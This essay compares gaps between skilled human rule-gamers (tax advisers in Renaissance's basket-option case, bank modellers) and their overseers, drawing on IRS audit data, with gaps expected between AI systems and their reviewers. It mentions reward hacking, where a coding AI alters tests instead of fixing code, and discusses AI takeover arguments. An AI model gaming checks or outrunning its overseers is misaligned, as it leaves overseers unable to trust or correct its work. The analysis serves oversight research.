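# How the skill gap between human rule-gamers and their overseers compares with the gaps expected from AI

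## What does the record of human gaming suggest about AI, and why does the size of the gap matter?

Most systems of rules depend on officials who check the work of people more skilled than they are. Suppose a manufacturer hires a tax adviser who has spent twenty years on lending between countries. She sets up a subsidiary in a low-tax country and has it lend money to the parent company. The parent deducts the interest from its profits at home, where tax is high, and the subsidiary is taxed on that interest at the low rate. The loan has a proper contract and a defensible rate of interest, and every form is in order. The law lets companies deduct interest because borrowing is a real cost of business, but this company has in effect borrowed from itself. The official who reviews the return has three years' experience and forty other files, and he may not notice this. If he does, he has to defend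 his objection against an adviser who has answered it many times before.

The case is invented but ordinary. The adviser is *gaming* the rule, which means meeting the letter of a rule or measure while defeating its purpose. The official is the *overseer*, meaning whoever checks the work and can correct or penalise it. Banking has the same two roles, since a bank's modellers calculate how much capital the bank must hold and a supervisor reviews their models. So does artificial intelligence. Developers train and judge AI systems by scores and tests, and a system sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the job. A coding system, for example, might alter the test instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the overseer is the person or other AI model that reviews the work.

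If AI systems become much more capable than their reviewers, the relationship starts to resemble the one between clever taxpayers and the tax office, but with a wider skill gap. People have long lived with clever gamers and outmatched officials, which raises the question of how much we can infer about AI from that experience.

### The argument for calm

Some writers find the human experience reassuring. Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

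1. Skilled people work hard at getting around rules, and earn good money doing it.
2. The officials who oversee them are usually less skilled at that particular work.
3. The damage has stayed limited. Tax avoidance costs governments money, but they go on collecting taxes.
4. So AI systems that game their objectives, and that are more capable than their overseers, need not bring catastrophe.

As worded, the conclusion is modest. The first three steps are enough to refute the claim that a skilled gamer and a weaker overseer must always end in disaster, since one counterexample defeats a universal claim. But people usually also want the argument to give them a reason to expect that AI gaming, like human gaming, will stay within bounds.

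The best-known version, in Grace's (2022) *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, concerns corporations. Grace breaks the standard case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be bad enough that achieving them leaves a future about as worthless as an empty universe; and the systems will be able to take control of the future from humans, either suddenly or by accumulating power and resources. She then applies the same argument to corporations. They pursue goals, and they can do things far beyond any individual. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity would want, and one that cares only about revenue might serve its owners well for a while and then do blatant harm. Grace grants that a few parts of the argument don't carry over, but she doesn't think they are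 essential. She concludes that the argument "proves too much about corporations", because if it were sound, corporations ought to be an existential threat, and hardly anyone thinks they are.

Grace's comparison is broader than the tax case because it covers everything an organisation wants and does, while gaming covers one rule at a time. But both involve a powerful optimiser with the wrong goal, weaker people trying to restrain it, and problems that have so far stayed manageable "for some definition of 'under control'".

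Grace also considers the reply that corporations may not have destroyed the world because they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. She answers that the original argument for AI catastrophe then has to include those conditions, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations. Critics have disputed the comparison between AI and corporations, but this point seems hard to deny. After listing the holes she sees in the argument, Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

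The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Economists call someone who hires help a principal and the person hired an agent. Because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often keep something extra, called an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson responded to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured stand-ins for what people want, and some of them game whatever standard people apply. Hanson argued that such losses plausibly grow in proportion to the activity, so producing twice as much value means losing about twice as much to unfaithful agents, which still leaves the principal better off. He wrote that research on agency has found many things that make the relation harder, including hidden information, noisy outcomes, and agents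 who are hard to replace or who coordinate easily, but that it "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic". Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, in effect infinitely smart ones, and the rents they predict are still modest.

Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom. He suspects the child is better off when the available advisers become more capable, and he puts the burden of argument on anyone who claims that AI is radically different.

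The models are limited as evidence because they usually assume that the principal, like the agent, is perfectly rational and knows every action open to the agent. That leaves no gap between them, whereas a real official may never have heard of the scheme in front of him. The young monarch does face a large gap, but Hanson offers only an intuition about that case, and a historical count of whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones would be stronger evidence. Two of the aggravating factors he lists, hidden information and easy coordination, might also get worse with AI, particularly where many copies of one system work side by side. The economic theory can still be useful. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls the risks of AI agents tremendous and analyses them using the same principal-agent theory, along with the common law of agency.

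### The missing premise

Steps 1 to 3 describe human gamers and human overseers. To extend them to AI, the argument needs an unstated assumption, either that AI systems will exceed their overseers in skill by about as much as tax advisers exceed tax officials, or that the size of the gap makes no difference.

We can try to measure whether AI systems will have a similar lead by comparing how far tax advisers are ahead of officials with how far AI systems are, or soon will be, ahead of the people and models that check them. The size of the gap would make no difference only if something limited the damage however badly outmatched the overseer was. Such mechanisms may exist. A government that loses too much revenue to interest deductions can cap them for everyone, and the cap constrains a brilliant adviser about as well as a good one, at least until somebody finds a way round it. But if the damage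 is limited because officials catch enough schemes to deter advisers, the size of the gap matters a great deal, because officials catch fewer schemes as the gap widens.

Some of Grace's arguments support the view that the size of the gap doesn't matter. Intelligence helps in gaining power, she argues, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and she knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually beat a lead in the others. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls well short of domination. She credits humanity's rise mostly to knowledge that people shared and accumulated. A genius in the stone age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean.

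Grace uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too alike for comparisons among them to show much. She puts the distance between the best and worst players at about 2,000 rating points, and the distance from amateur play down to random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800, a range she takes from guesses on a chess forum. The human spread is therefore wide, at least in chess, which is fair evidence that money, law and allies can still matter when skill differs as much as it does among humans. How far this holds above the top of the human range is a separate question. The comparison between elephants and gnats does not settle it, because the two compete for very little.

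### Depth, speed, number and breadth

"More capable" covers several different advantages, and the record of human gaming may be informative about some of them and nearly silent on others. It helps to split the capability gap into four:

- **Depth** is how good the gamer is at the task itself. The adviser sees an arrangement that the official would not have thought of.
- **Speed** is how quickly the gamer works. She can design the next arrangement while the official is still reading about the last one.
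- **Number** is how many gamers are at work. A thousand advisers of quite ordinary skill could swamp an office whose staff already have forty files each.
- **Breadth** is how many fields the gamer commands at once. The loan scheme draws on the tax law of two countries, on company law and on corporate finance, and few individuals know all of that well.

The list resembles the security technologist Bruce Schneier's account of AI speed, scale and scope in the finding of loopholes.

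Depth depends on what Grace calls headroom, the room for improvement above human level. Noughts and crosses has none, because a machine cannot beat a careful person who plays within the rules. Weather forecasting may have little, because chaos limits what anyone can predict. In a contest, success depends on being better than the opponent, so more skill keeps helping for as long as the opponent keeps competing. Gaming a rule against an active overseer is a contest, so by Grace's reasoning we should expect it to have headroom, though a law can also have no loopholes left worth finding.

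Extra speed helps most where thinking time is the bottleneck, and less where an adviser must wait for a court date. Delay can also hurt the overseer, because changing a statute can take years and a fast gamer may have moved on by then.

Depth of thinking cannot always replace a large number of thinkers. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician, worked on it. She therefore thinks the total quantity of AI thinking matters. In her view, AI systems that together slightly exceed one von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, but systems that together match a million present-day civilisations probably can. She is less reassuring about breadth, because she guesses that AI systems easily outdo people at drawing on humanity's accumulated knowledge.

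The overseer has help too. The official in the example has a database, a manual, colleagues, and perhaps software that flags odd loans. The *absolute* gap compares the gamer with an unaided overseer, while the *relative* gap takes the overseer's own tools and assistants into account. Grace argues that the fair comparison for advanced AI is with humans who have state-of-the-art tools. She wrote that an AI system that made art on its own initiative would be far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. In law, she imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defenders, with everything staying much the same.

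The relative gap might not close completely. Grace gives three reasons why a system that pursues a goal by itself could keep an edge over a person with a tool. An equivalent tool may not exist. A system that pursues the final goal can fit every intermediate choice to it, whereas a tool that handles one part of the job cannot. And using one's own faculties is smoother than operating a device, so a person who multiplies quickly in her head does so more often than one who has to fetch a calculator. Grace expects this smoothness to matter most for brief, fast, unimportant tasks, since anyone making a large financial decision will fetch the calculator. If Grace is right, an assisted human overseer is better suited to a two-year tax audit than to a market in which trades take a fraction of a second.

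### Putting a number on the lead

Chess has a standard way of turning a lead in skill into a forecast. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. With the gamer in the place of the stronger player and the overseer in the place of the weaker, the usual formula is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the gamer's lead in points and p is the overseer's chance of winning. Strictly, p is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win.

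For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is 100/400, or 0.25. Ten to the power 0.25 is about 1.78, so p is 1/(1 + 1.78), or 36%. The overseer loses more often than not but still has a real chance. At 400 points the power of ten is 10, and p is 1/11, about 9%. At 800 points it is 100, and p is 1/101, about 1%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a slightly different table in its rating regulations. It gives the weaker player 36% at a gap of 100 points and 8% at 400, and rounds the chance down to zero beyond 735. The formula never reaches zero, but neither deserves much trust at such large gaps, because the weaker player scores so rarely that there is little data to check them against.

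A grandmaster rated 2500 is an extremely strong player, but against an opponent rated 2800 the formula gives him an expected score of about 15%. That 300-point gap is close to the full distance between an ordinary grandmaster and the top of the world list. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 at 2804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind him.

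Chess engines are rated much higher. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines by playing them against each other, rated the engine Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, at 3792 on its May 2026 list for fast games. That is 988 points above Carlsen's 2804, a gap more than three times his lead over the 2500 grandmaster. Under the formula, Carlsen's expected score is about 0.3%, or one win or two draws in roughly 300 games.

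That figure is only a rough indication, because a rating measures results against others in the same pool, and these two ratings come from separate pools. Carlsen earned his against humans, with far more time on the clock. Stockfish earned its rating against other programs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the time control as two minutes a game plus one second a move, with the timing matched to a reference processor. The choice of list makes a large difference. Stockfish 18 is rated 4103 in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), but that list is for Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the starting position. Using that rating would cut Carlsen's expected score to about 0.06%, and we can't tell how much of the change comes from the newer engine and how much from the different game and pool.

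Even a perfect rating would miss much of what happens in law or finance. In chess both sides see the whole board, start level and play under rules that neither can change. A tax official has incomplete information, but he can demand documents, call in a specialist and choose which cases to fight. His superiors can also change the rules, as FIDE has done with chess ratings. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) recounts that in the summer of 2025 Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine rating points by winning all eleven of his games in weak tournaments, where his strongest opponent was rated 2250. FIDE's regulations treated any difference above 400 points as exactly 400, so even a near-certain win earned him 0.8 of a point. Whatever his reasons for entering, the points he gained were allowed by the rules but gave no new information about his strength.

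FIDE then withdrew the 400-point limit for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters, effective 1 October 2025. According to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, a 2650 grandmaster now gains nothing for beating a 1900 player, and loses five points for a draw and ten for a loss. The officials who closed the loophole had to notice a pattern in published results and have the authority to act on it, but they didn't have to be anywhere near as good at chess as Nakamura. Checking finished work, which AI researchers call verification, can be much easier than producing it. When it is, an Elo gap in the underlying skill overstates the overseer's disadvantage.

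A rating can also understate the overseer's disadvantage. Every chess game counts the same, whereas one bad position at a bank can outweigh a thousand harmless ones. A rating also describes one player at one board, so it measures depth under a given time limit but leaves out number and most of breadth. An official who would win a third of his cases against one adviser may lose nearly all of them by default when two hundred advisers file at once.

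A more basic obstacle to rating tax advisers or bank modellers in this way is that Elo's method requires known results. In chess every result is known, but a tax authority knows only about the schemes it has challenged and how those disputes ended. A scheme that fully succeeds looks like an ordinary return in its files. Measuring the human gap therefore means relying on indirect signs, such as what each side pays its experts, how long those experts have been doing the work, and how often an audit of a complicated return ends without any change.

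## How far ahead of tax authorities are elite tax advisers?

A scheme can get past a tax authority because the official who reads the return lacks the skill to see what is wrong with it. It may also succeed because the office has too few people to read the return, or because an official spots the problem but can't prove it before the legal deadline. These cases look much alike in the statistics, since in each one the return stands as the taxpayer filed it.

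The comparison with AI depends on why advisers win. If they win because they are more skilled than officials, the tax system is an example of rules surviving a wide skill gap. If they win because tax authorities have too few staff, much less skilled advisers would have won too, and the record shows little about how large a skill gap the system can survive.

The figures here are for partnerships in the United States. A partnership usually pays no income tax. It passes its profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns. A partner can be another partnership, so income may pass through many tiers before it reaches someone who owes tax on it. In some structures, income even flows back into the partnership it came from. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, have to trace the income along this whole path to check whether the right people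 paid.

### Few audits, and few changes

In *Tax Enforcement* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20,052 partnerships had at least $100 million in assets and at least 100 partners in tax year 2019, nearly seven times as many as in 2002. These partnerships had also become harder to follow, as the number with 20 or more tiers rose from 36 in 2002 to more than 6,000 in 2019.

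The IRS audited 54 of the 20,052, or about 0.3%. For tax year 2007 it had audited 109 out of 7,865, or 1.4%. Part of the fall is due to growth in the group, since even 109 audits would have reached only about 0.5% of it in 2019. The rest reflects a loss of staff. IRS officials told GAO that tight budgets had stopped them from replacing people who left, and the staff for audits and tax collection fell from 42,334 full-time posts in fiscal 2007 to 29,701 in fiscal 2019. Almost 81% of the audits for tax years 2010 to 2018 ended with no change to the return, more than double the rate for large corporations.

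The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog for the IRS, uses a much lower threshold for "large" partnerships. Its report *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) counts every partnership with at least $10 million in assets, regardless of how many partners it has. Returns from these partnerships rose from 140,577 for tax year 2011 to 334,686 for 2023, while the audit rate fell from 2.7% to under 0.1%. The 2023 rate could still rise, since the IRS generally has three years from filing to examine a return. But the rate was already down to 0.1% for tax year 2019, so the drop isn't just an effect of recent returns still being open to audit.

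TIGTA also tracked what happened after the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships in October 2023 about discrepancies in their balance sheets. The totals at the end of one year should match those at the start of the next, and a partnership has to attach an explanation if they don't. The IRS asked for a correction or an explanation, and warned that not replying, or replying inadequately, could lead to an audit. Of the 483 partnerships, 163 did not reply. The IRS accepted 138 replies and rejected 182, often for lack of evidence or documents. That left 345 partnerships, about 71%, with a discrepancy they had not satisfactorily explained.

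In April 2024 the IRS decided not to audit any of these partnerships, whether they had ignored its letter or hired an expensive adviser to answer it. Managers had planned for two agents to review each reply at the same time, but they were short of staff, so the second review had to wait for the first. The delay mattered because the IRS normally won't open an audit with less than twelve months left before the time limit, which for these 2021 returns expired in 2025. Agents had found the discrepancies and judged the answers inadequate, so skill was hardly the obstacle at this stage.

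Staffing has since worsened. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) found that about 33% of revenue agents, who examine the financial records of people and businesses, left between January 2025 and January 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the whole examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. The drop looks a little larger because a hiring drive had just raised the number from 20,098.

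Departures on this scale reduce skill as well as staff numbers. Many of those who left had eleven or more years at the IRS, and 40% of all employees aged 55 or over left. According to TIGTA, the IRS also temporarily moved 1,173 people into taxpayer services to work as telephone representatives or their managers, and more than half of them came from the three highest pay grades in the data.

Taxpayers nonetheless paid a record $5.3 trillion in federal tax in fiscal 2025, which fits the argument for calm. But one year is a short test, and Journal of Accountancy also reported that TIGTA expects the effects of the cuts to show more clearly over time.

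### Why one study finds $20 for every dollar spent

The evidence conflicts on whether auditing large partnerships is worthwhile. According to GAO, audits that changed a large partnership's return lowered its reported income by an average of $264,000. But TIGTA's report on large partnerships cites a study in which each dollar spent on auditing complex partnerships brings in $20.

*The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures* (Hess, Black and colleagues, 2025) used confidential IRS records for tax years 2013 to 2015 to map who owned what. It divided the extra tax that would follow from auditors' proposed assessments by the cost of the auditors' time plus overheads. The ratio was about 20 to 1 for complex partnerships and about 10 to 1 for simple ones, compared with 2.5 to 1 for corporations in earlier work.

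The two results can both be right because they measure different things. GAO's number is the change in the partnership's income, but the partners pay the tax. Suppose a partnership has assigned most of its profit to a partner that owes no tax. An auditor who moves that profit to a partner in the top bracket raises a lot of tax without changing the partnership's total income. If the auditor also allows an expense the partnership forgot to deduct, the total goes down. GAO reports the IRS's caution that an adjustment can affect partners' tax bills in different ways, which the average doesn't capture.

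The groups of partnerships differ even more. In Hess and colleagues, "complex" means having an owner that isn't an individual, or more than one tier of ownership, and over half of the complex cases contain only a single partnership. Audited partnerships averaged $1.5 million in assets, far below either watchdog's threshold. The study also excluded networks with more than a million linked entities, which could not be untangled without data identifying the entities. This exclusion removed many of the most complex structures in the country.

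| Source | Partnerships covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | At least $100 million in assets and 100 partners | 0.3% audited (2019); almost 81% of audits without change (2010–2018) |
| TIGTA | At least $10 million in assets | Audit rate down from 2.7% (2011) to under 0.1% (2023) |
| Hess and colleagues | Nearly all sizes, without the largest networks; audited ones average $1.5 million in assets | About half of audits led to extra tax (2013–2015) |

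The $20 also needs a smaller correction, because TIGTA describes it as revenue that the IRS gets back, while Hess and colleagues counted proposed assessments, which taxpayers can contest or fail to pay. The study is good evidence that the IRS audited too few medium-sized partnerships with slightly complex ownership. It is much weaker evidence that another dollar spent auditing a $10 billion fund with 25 tiers would bring in $20, and elite advisers work for clients of that kind.

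### What a no-change result shows

An audit may end without a change because the return was clean, because the IRS picked the wrong return, or because the auditor missed a scheme. GAO says the 80% figure may mean that the IRS isn't choosing the riskiest returns or doesn't know how to find noncompliance in these businesses. IRS officials had studied the rate at length, and one said it had been hard to figure out.

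The no-change rate alone doesn't show how often auditors miss something they should correct, because it depends on two unknowns. Let g be the share of audited returns that contain something an auditor ought to correct, and d the chance that the auditor finds it and makes the correction stick. The share of audits that end in a change is g × d, which is about 0.19 for GAO's large partnerships. That figure could mean that every audited return needed correcting and auditors succeeded with 19% of them, or that only 19% needed correcting and auditors succeeded with all of those.

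In the pessimistic case, the Elo formula gives the advisers a lead of about 250 points, somewhat less than the gap between an ordinary grandmaster and Magnus Carlsen. In the optimistic case, they have almost no lead. The lead could be larger than 250 points, because some of the audit changes will have corrected honest mistakes, which means auditors caught fewer schemes than the calculation assumes. The calculation also attributes every failure to a skill gap, including audits that ran out of time, which overstates the lead.

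The IRS may well often run out of time to audit large partnerships. For tax years 2007 to 2018, GAO found an average of 1,090 days between the filing of a large partnership's return and the end of the audit, five days short of the three-year limit. The IRS can ask the taxpayer for an extension, but fewer than 1% of the audits had one. It doesn't record how many audits it closed because the limit was approaching. The audit itself lasted 614 days on average, but examiners charged only 345 hours to it, or about nine working weeks. An adviser doesn't need exceptional skill against an examiner who has nine weeks to understand twenty tiers of ownership. The adviser also has a strong incentive to answer the IRS's letters slowly.

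The IRS finds something to change in most of its audits of large corporations, which can presumably afford advisers as good as any partnership's. If superior advice were enough to defeat an audit, corporations should do better than they do. The higher no-change rate for partnerships therefore suggests a cause specific to partnerships, such as their tiers or partnership law, which the IRS ranks among the most complex parts of tax law. The comparison is rough, because GAO counts a change to any reported item for partnerships and a change in tax owed for corporations.

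The IRS has also tried to select its cases more carefully. For a programme aimed at the largest partnerships, specialists and software chose 82 returns for tax year 2021. By the end of 2025 the IRS had closed 36 of these cases, 33 of them (92%) without a change. TIGTA infers that the selection may need more work. That may be right, but the final rate for the 82 will probably be lower than 92%, because 43 audits were still running and quick audits are the most likely to end without a change. Hess and colleagues found a cluster of complex audits that closed after about four hours, a large part of them without a change, while audits longer than 200 hours were more likely to lead to a large assessment.

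An auditor who has found something is also more likely to keep going, so the long audits don't prove that extra hours produce results. To separate missed schemes from clean returns, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of closed audits with a stronger team and no deadline. In a related review, IRS specialists had by September 2024 examined 51 randomly chosen returns that the agency's selection model had rated as no risk. This kind of review tests how well the IRS chooses which returns to audit, but it can't show what an ordinary auditor would have missed.

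### The basket options of Renaissance Technologies

The tax dispute involving Renaissance Technologies ran for so long in public that skill, staff and time can be followed separately. Renaissance is an investment firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, and its Medallion fund trades on statistical models. Fox Business reported in *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay* that the fund held about $15 billion, all of it belonging to employees and selected friends and relatives, and that it had outperformed almost every other hedge fund. Medallion generally holds its investments briefly, sometimes for seconds.

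That habit raises taxes, because American law taxes an individual's gains at a lower rate if the asset was held for more than a year. From 2003 to 2012 the top federal rate was 15% on these long-term gains and 35% on short-term ones, and nearly everything Medallion earned by trading was short-term.

Basket options offered a way around this. A bank bought a large basket of securities in its own name and sold the fund an option, a contract whose value followed the basket's performance. Renaissance's models directed the trading inside the basket, so individual securities were bought and sold throughout the day while the option stayed in place. After more than a year, the fund exercised the option and reported the whole profit as one long-term gain. On $100 of profit, a partner in the top bracket would owe $15 in tax, compared with $35 if the fund had traded the securities directly.

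Once someone has laid out the arrangement, its weak point is easy to explain. People who buy ordinary options bet on assets they don't manage. Renaissance picked the trades and took the profits, much as an owner would, and putting the account in the bank's name changed little except the tax. Courts have doctrines for disregarding such labels.

Accounts differ on when Renaissance began using the options. Fox Business gives 2005, while Senate investigators traced them back to 1999. The IRS understood the scheme by November 2010 at the latest, when its lawyers argued in a memorandum on a contract of this type that the fund was the real owner of the securities and that the contract was not an option for tax purposes. In July 2014 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing on basket options and published its findings. It estimated that about $6.8 billion in tax was at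 stake for Renaissance. FA Magazine repeated that figure in 2019, when it reported that the IRS Office of Appeals, which reviews disputes inside the agency, had rejected another manager's use of the same device. Renaissance's own case was still open then.

The dispute ended in September 2021 without a court ruling on Renaissance's options. Reuters (2021) saw a letter in which Peter Brown, the firm's chief executive, told investors that it had settled after working through the appeals process. The board chose to settle "rather than risking a worse outcome". A person familiar with the matter put the cost at up to $7 billion.

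Accounting Today's *Hedge fund founder to pay IRS billions in back taxes* reports that members of the board had to pay interest and penalties, and that Simons paid a further $670 million over a separate problem with tax on dividends. The other Medallion investors agreed to pay 80% of the additional tax, with interest. At the rates above, the additional tax on $100 of profit is $20, and 80% of it is $16. Such an investor therefore paid a total of $31 before interest, compared with the $35 he would have owed without the scheme. Leaving legal costs aside, that is a mild result given that the IRS had won most of the argument.

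The settlement came sixteen years after the first options if we count from 2005, and twenty-two if we count from 1999. The IRS took between five and eleven of those years to object in writing, and almost eleven more to reach the settlement. A gap in skill can explain at most the first period, and perhaps not all of it, since a scheme that nobody has audited can go unnoticed for years however able the auditors are. The second period was taken up by procedure, and would have been almost as long even if the IRS's lawyers had been the best in the country.

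The case also shows that a skill gap helps rule-gamers only if it is in a skill their overseers need to catch them. Renaissance's researchers were probably further ahead of IRS staff at predicting prices than any tax adviser is at tax law, but this did them little good, because a lawyer can ask who controls an account without understanding the model that trades in it. The legal device came from banks and their advisers, whose lead over the IRS was much smaller. This gives some support to the view that weaker overseers can cope with stronger gamers. But we know about basket options because the IRS caught them, and the billions of dollars involved and a Senate inquiry drew attention to them. A scheme worth $3 million a year to its owner would not have attracted that attention.

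### Looking for skill itself

The study by Hess and colleagues comes closest to observing skill directly, though only in passing. It uses the examining agent's federal employee grade, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15, as a measure of audit experience. Audits by higher-grade agents were more likely to end with the taxpayer owing extra tax. We'd expect this if the overseer's skill matters, but managers assign the cases and may give senior agents the ones more likely to produce extra tax.

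Partnerships that paid someone to prepare their return were less likely to face extra tax, which might be because good preparers hide schemes well or just because they make fewer mistakes. The researchers then tested whether clever planning could explain why complex partnerships more often escape an assessment. They reran the analysis for partnerships that used a "sophisticated" preparer, and separately for those with at least one partner whose taxable income exceeded $1 million. If planners were outwitting the IRS, the effect of complexity should have been clearest in these groups. The effect was not statistically significant in either group, but it was significant among partnerships without such a wealthy partner.

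This counts slightly against the picture of the brilliant adviser who easily outwits the tax office, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. The group with sophisticated preparers was small, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The definition of "sophisticated" is also odd, because a preparer had to sign more than four thousand partnership returns a year to qualify. That favors big firms with a lot of routine business, while a boutique that designs structures for thirty very rich families would count as unsophisticated.

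So neither agent grade nor preparer size is a good measure of skill. Fees and court results are more obvious measures, but they have problems too. An adviser's fee depends on the tax at stake as well as her ability, because a client who could save $100 million will pay a lot for a small advantage. Court results by quality of counsel cover only the disputes that both sides chose to litigate, so they leave out Renaissance, which involved some of the largest sums.

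A tax authority may also have expertise that doesn't reach the officials who need it. The IRS employs specialists in particular industries and areas of tax law, and its staff in three of GAO's four discussion groups said they got the specialist help they needed. Yet TIGTA reports that the IRS division for large businesses found some examiners consulting these specialists late in an audit or not at all. The division now brings specialists in before assigning the case. An examiner who never consults a specialist has only their own skill to match against the adviser's, even though the IRS as a whole may be only a little behind the adviser.

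## How far ahead of supervisors are bank modellers and high-speed traders?

It is slightly easier to see what overseers miss in banking than in tax. Tax authorities never find out about the schemes that work perfectly. But a bank that understates the risk of its loans has made a forecast, and within a few years the borrowers have either repaid or defaulted, so anyone with the records can compare the forecast with the result.

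Whether bank supervisors are less skilled than bankers is a separate question, though most people seem to assume they are. In 2010 *The Economist* wrote that junior supervisors "will always struggle to keep tabs on smarter, better-paid types". If so, it is odd that governments tolerate the gap, since they could presumably pay for better supervisors.

### Why the more attractive job gets the less skilled workers

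*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) offers an explanation for the skill gap that doesn't depend on banks having more money than the government. In its model, workers of high and low skill choose between banking and regulation, and skill is equally useful in both. A skilled banker is more likely to make a project succeed, and a skilled regulator is more likely to establish whether a banker has misbehaved. Regulatory work also has an attraction besides the salary, such as the satisfaction of public service or experience that helps a later career.

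Bond and Glode illustrate the argument with a hypothetical example in a plain-language summary. A high-skill worker is worth $600,000 to a bank and a low-skill worker $300,000, and competition among banks drives pay up to those amounts. Both workers would accept $150,000 less to work as regulators. The agency must therefore pay $450,000 for the high-skill worker and $150,000 for the low-skill one, or three times as much for someone twice as productive. For $450,000 it can hire either one high-skill investigator or three low-skill ones, who together get 50% more done.

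The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let q be a worker's chance of success, p the value of a success to a bank, and b the net attraction of regulatory work, meaning its non-financial benefit minus whatever a banker can expect to gain by misbehaving. A bank pays qp on average, so the agency has to pay qp − b. Its cost per successful investigation is

(qp − b)/q = p − b/q

If b is positive, b/q shrinks as q rises, so each success costs more when a skilled person achieves it. An agency that wants the most results for its budget therefore hires high-skill workers only once it has run out of low-skill ones. A larger budget lets the agency hire more regulators, but it doesn't make them more skilled than the bankers.

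The gap reverses if b is negative, which happens when misbehaviour is worth more to people than public service. Bond and Glode suggest police and criminals as a possible example. Criminals aren't paid for any honest output, so the police may end up with the more skilled workers. A gap in the gamers' favour is thus typical of fields where the same skill also earns a good honest living, such as banking and tax advice.

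In the model, financial booms make regulation less effective. Banks raise pay during a boom, and the most skilled regulators are the first to leave. The chance of catching a misbehaving banker then falls, so misbehaviour increases. A cut in the agency's budget has the same effect.

In Bond and Glode's model, a boom also widens the skill gap if the agency still has some high-skill staff to lose. If all its staff are low-skill, the gap narrows, because those who leave for banking lower the average skill there. Bond and Glode give the common belief that the gap widens in booms as one reason for their study.

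Supervision gets worse in both cases. If 100 low-skill regulators can each investigate five bankers and succeed a third of the time, they produce about 167 useful reports on 1,000 bankers, so a misbehaving banker has a 17% chance of being caught. If 20 of the regulators move to banks, the remaining 80 produce 133 reports on 1,020 bankers, and the chance falls to 13% even though nobody has become less skilled. The recent staff losses at the IRS may have weakened its audits partly in this way.

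Weak enforcement can also lead to weaker enforcement. It makes banking more lucrative, which raises the pay an agency must offer, so the agency can afford fewer people. Two countries with similar budgets may therefore have very different amounts of misbehaviour.

In the model, a regulator's chance of uncovering the truth depends on the regulator's skill but not the banker's, so a brilliant banker is as easy to catch as a mediocre one. This limits its use for the comparison with AI, because it explains why a gap would persist but doesn't show how much damage a wider gap does. It also doesn't establish how large the gap is, since it starts from the common perception that bankers are more skilled.

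### How talented are people in finance?

Some of the best evidence on talent comes from Sweden, where military aptitude tests were compulsory for men until 2007. They took them at about 18, before most had chosen a career. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2022) matched the results to earnings records for 1990 to 2017. The tests covered logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and a psychologist interviewed each man for 25 minutes to assess traits such as persistence and emotional stability.

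Men in finance scored higher than other men in the private sector on every measure. Their lead was largest in cognitive ability, at 0.85 points on a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, or a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, a randomly chosen man in finance would outscore one from the rest of the private sector about 62% of the time. That is equivalent to an Elo lead of only about 80 points. The top 1% and 5% of earners in finance were further ahead, at about one standard deviation above the average for the whole population.

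People in law, consulting and accounting scored higher on cognitive tests than people in finance. If general ability determined how hard people are to oversee, we would expect tax advisers to be at least as hard to oversee as bankers.

The study doesn't show how far bankers are ahead of their supervisors, because its main sample leaves out the public sector. Supervisors probably also score above the private-sector average, since many of them have studied economics, law or accounting. In that case, the typical banker's lead over them in general ability is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations and could be close to zero. But a test taken at 18 doesn't measure what someone has since learned from ten years of work on one bank's models. Most of the expertise a supervisor faces probably comes from that kind of experience.

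Pay is a poor guide to the skill gap. The economists Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef found that pay and education in American finance rose together after deregulation in the 1980s, and took this as a sign that the industry needed more skill. In Sweden, average pay in finance rose from about 110% of pay in the rest of the private sector in the mid-1980s to 170% in 2014, but Böhm and colleagues found no increase in talent there from 1990 on, either on average or at the top.

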